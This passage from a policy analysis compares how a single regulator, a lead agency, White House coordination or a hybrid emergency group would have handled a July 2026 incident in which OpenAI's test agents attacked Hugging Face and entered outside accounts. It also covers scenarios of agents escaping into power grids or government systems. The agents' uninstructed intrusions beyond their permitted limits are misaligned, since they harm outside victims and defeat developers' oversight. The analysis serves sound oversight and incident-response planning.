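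The regulator might have misjudged those reports, as OpenAI's staff did. But its evaluators wouldn't have had to meet the company's research deadlines, so they would have had less reason to let the tests continue. A halt in June could have prevented the attack. By July 20 the attack had been over for a week, but a halt could still have stopped other tests. OpenAI has said its models also got into a few outside accounts during other evaluations.

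A regulator could also have identified the source sooner. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, the regulator could have asked each of the five to ten frontier developers to check whether the agent was theirs. Nobody had that job in July, and OpenAI made the connection four days later.

The most likely obstacles would have been the wording of the law and the person in charge. A statute that covered only released models or excluded incidents during structured tests would have given the regulator no authority over the incident. A secretary worried about American competitiveness might have refused to halt a leading company's research. After the attack, the regulator could have demanded OpenAI's records, though it would have been a poor judge of any testing plan it had approved.

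### Under a lead agency

A lead agency modeled on Rep. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would probably have changed the July outcome very little. OpenAI would have told the bill's center about the attack only if its voluntary agreement covered incidents. The bill's confidentiality clause might then have kept Commerce from using OpenAI's information to regulate the company. The center's director could not have ordered a halt and would have had to persuade the Commerce secretary to use export controls.

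A lead agency's advantage would have been its working relationships. CISA deals with companies that have been attacked, and CAISI deals with the developers. If their staff had worked together before July, CAISI could have called the developers the day it saw Hugging Face's announcement, but OpenAI wouldn't have had to search its logs.

Under Lieu's bill the lead, Homeland Security, could order shutdowns, though perhaps not after an attack that began in a structured test.

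### Under White House coordination

If the Super Intelligence Force had existed in July, its leaders would probably have demanded an immediate report, as they did after Anthropic disclosed its visa applications in October. OpenAI would have had strong political reasons to comply. The White House could have brought together the FBI, CISA, the NSA and Commerce within hours, more easily than any department could.

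The task force also has a useful definition in the voluntary incident-handling practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on October 16. Hoefer explains that the practices cover cases in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify. The agencies also want reports of near misses, records that nobody can secretly alter, and a study of causes before a system resumes operation.

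The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, prefers flexible arrangements like these. In August he said the administration was building a network of contacts that could adapt when something happened, and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). Such a network helps once someone reports an incident, but in May and June OpenAI didn't recognize that it had anything to report, and in the Medicare case it didn't tell the Australian government for at least ten days after it learned of the access.

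The White House could have asked OpenAI to stop, or told Commerce to use export controls to force it to stop. OpenAI could have refused the request or challenged the order. The president could also have decided that stopping the research would help China. The table compares all four arrangements, and only its July column describes real events.

| Function | July 2026 | Single regulator (judgment) | Lead agency (judgment) | White House coordination (judgment) |
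|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set rules | No federal containment rule | Binding containment standard | Voluntary standards | Company promises |
| See inside | No federal duty to report | Evaluators inside; reports required by law | Reports if the company agrees | Reports under political pressure |
| Test models | CAISI tested GPT-5.6; the main model was internal | Tests before internal use | Tests of models the company offers | Depends on other agencies' testers |
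| Decide on a halt | OpenAI stopped its own model | Commerce secretary may order it | Director may only recommend it | President's staff may ask, or have Commerce try export controls |
| Respond | Hugging Face contained the attack | Regulator deals with the developer; FBI and CISA with the victim | Agencies share staff and findings | White House brings agencies together within hours |
| Learn | OpenAI set the outside reviewers' limits | Can demand records, but may be judging its own work | Can study what the company shares | Company audits stay private |
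| Likeliest obstacle | Nobody had to report or ask | Narrow legal coverage or an unwilling secretary | Company or other agencies ignore it | Company refuses or the president disagrees |

### If the system reaches critical infrastructure

Suppose the agents had entered a power company's control systems instead of Hugging Face's servers. Gold reports concern in the industry that a future test could end this way. A single regulator working alone would fail here. It could order OpenAI to shut down the agents, but it would have no authority over the power company, so someone else would have to keep the electricity on.

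Shutting down the developer's computers might not be enough either. During the July attack, OpenAI's models used accounts on four other services, and OpenAI later notified the owners. A regulator with authority only over developers couldn't turn off a system running on another company's machines.

White House coordination would work best in the first hours, since the president's staff could put the Energy Department in charge, as they did after the Colonial Pipeline attack. A lead agency would do fairly well if it had already practiced with CISA and the department concerned. Either would still need someone with legal authority to make the developer stop.

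### If a government agency runs the system

If the Pentagon was running the model when it escaped, a regulator whose statute covered only companies would have no authority. State law wouldn't help much, because California excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, according to Mayer Brown.

A lead agency would fail more badly, since it can't give orders to a department of equal rank. If the NSA were the lead, it might have to judge a system that it or the rest of the Pentagon was running. A company that supplied the model might also know about the escape but be unable to discuss it because of secrecy rules.

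White House coordination works best in this case if the president wants the system stopped, because only the White House has authority over every agency that might be involved. Congress could also write a statute that covers federal operators, as the select agent rules for dangerous pathogens cover military laboratories. An equivalent rule for AI would probably work for ordinary research but much less well for a secret military operation.

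### If the White House disagrees with the technical staff

White House officials might want a model to keep running after government testers concluded that its developer couldn't control it. White House coordination would then fail completely, because nobody in the arrangement could overrule them. A lead agency in an executive department would do little better, judging by how easily the White House silenced CAISI in May 2026.

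A regulator would hold up somewhat better, because if the president dismissed its head, courts and state officials could still enforce parts of the law. California's attorney general, for example, opened an investigation of the July attack. The regulator might still not order a halt.

The White House could also want to stop a model that the testers consider safe. Anthropic's dispute over Fable came close to this case. A regulator with a written standard and a quick appeals process would protect a developer better than an urgent letter from the Commerce secretary.

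### A regulator with a standing emergency group

No single structure handles all three variations, but the structures have different enough weaknesses that combining them makes sense. A regulator could oversee developers day to day, and a group of agencies with tasks assigned in advance could handle incidents that spread beyond a developer. The group would extend Directive 41 to damage caused by a developer's own AI agents. No source has tested this design, so the division of work below is a judgment.

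| Task | Lead | Power it would use |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system at the developer | Regulator | New power to order a halt |
| Protect victims and restore services | CISA, or the sector's department if an essential service is at risk | Existing technical help and emergency powers |
| Collect evidence and find out whether a person directed the system | FBI | Existing investigative powers |
| Look for foreign involvement | DNI's office, with the NSA | Existing intelligence powers |
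| Settle disputes among agencies | White House, by a fixed deadline | President's authority over agencies |
| Find the causes afterward | Independent board | New power to demand records |

The regulator should be able to order a halt without the other agencies' agreement, because each extra approval makes an emergency order slower and less likely. The group would meet automatically when a system entered outside computers without permission, so nobody would first have to decide whether the incident justified a meeting.

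Developers would report in two steps. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice when a full report would interfere with the response, followed by a thorough report after the incident ends or when officials ask for one. A rule could require the notice within 24 hours whenever outsiders are affected. GovAI also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.

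Under this design, the regulator would have known about the May activity by mid-June. Hugging Face's July 16 announcement would have brought the group together, and the regulator would have asked every developer to search its records. CISA could have arranged for Hugging Face's analysts to use leading models. Afterward, the board could have examined the events of both May and July. The attack would still have happened if the regulator had underestimated the June reports.

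The Medicare case would have improved less. Notice within a day of discovery would have cut the 84 days to between 45 and 75, and only better monitoring could have cut them much further. The law would also have to require OpenAI or the regulator to inform foreign governments. Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider mandatory incident reporting with deadlines, and Albanese said the country would create an AI safety regulator.

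The hybrid works well if the incident spreads into infrastructure. It works for a government-run system only if the statute covers federal operators, and the White House would still decide about secret systems. It only partly protects against a White House that overrules its experts, because the president could fire the regulator's head and would settle disputes in the emergency group.

### Cost, delay and the handover

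The hybrid would cost more than any of the three structures alone. Placing three evaluators in each of five to ten companies would take 15 to 30 people, up to the size of CAISI's entire current staff, before the regulator had written a rule or investigated anything. Developers would also have to report to one more agency, in a country that already has dozens of cyber reporting rules. The emergency group would cost much less, because its members already exist and would mainly need staff time for planning and exercises.

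Delay is a more serious objection to the single regulator, which needs a statute. On December 4, the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could make it into a final law. Most of the SAFE Act would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. Detailed rules can take longer still, as CISA's unfinished incident reporting rule shows. A president could create the emergency group immediately by directive, as Obama did for cyberattacks. But until Congress acted, nobody in the group could legally order a developer to stop.

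The hardest problem is the handover from routine oversight to the emergency group. Hugging Face first reported an ordinary crime by an unknown attacker, and OpenAI first saw suspicious activity on its own network. Under the hybrid, the FBI might start investigating one half of the incident and the regulator the other, without either knowing that the two were connected. Automatic meetings and a shared record of reports would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

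The regulator and the FBI would also want different things from the developer. A regulator needs engineers to admit quickly what went wrong, but a prosecutor could use that admission against the company. Hoefer warns that the most useful reports would also be the most valuable to plaintiffs and prosecutors. GovAI suggests piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. That protection would have to exclude concealment and recklessness, and a company unsure where those limits lay would probably consult its lawyers before contacting the regulator.

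Some conflicts have simple solutions. If the regulator wanted a model shut down and the FBI wanted it intact as evidence, the developer could deactivate and encrypt it, as OpenAI did. Other conflicts would be discovered only in exercises, which help only if somebody acts on the results in time. The government failed to do so after its 2019 pandemic exercise.
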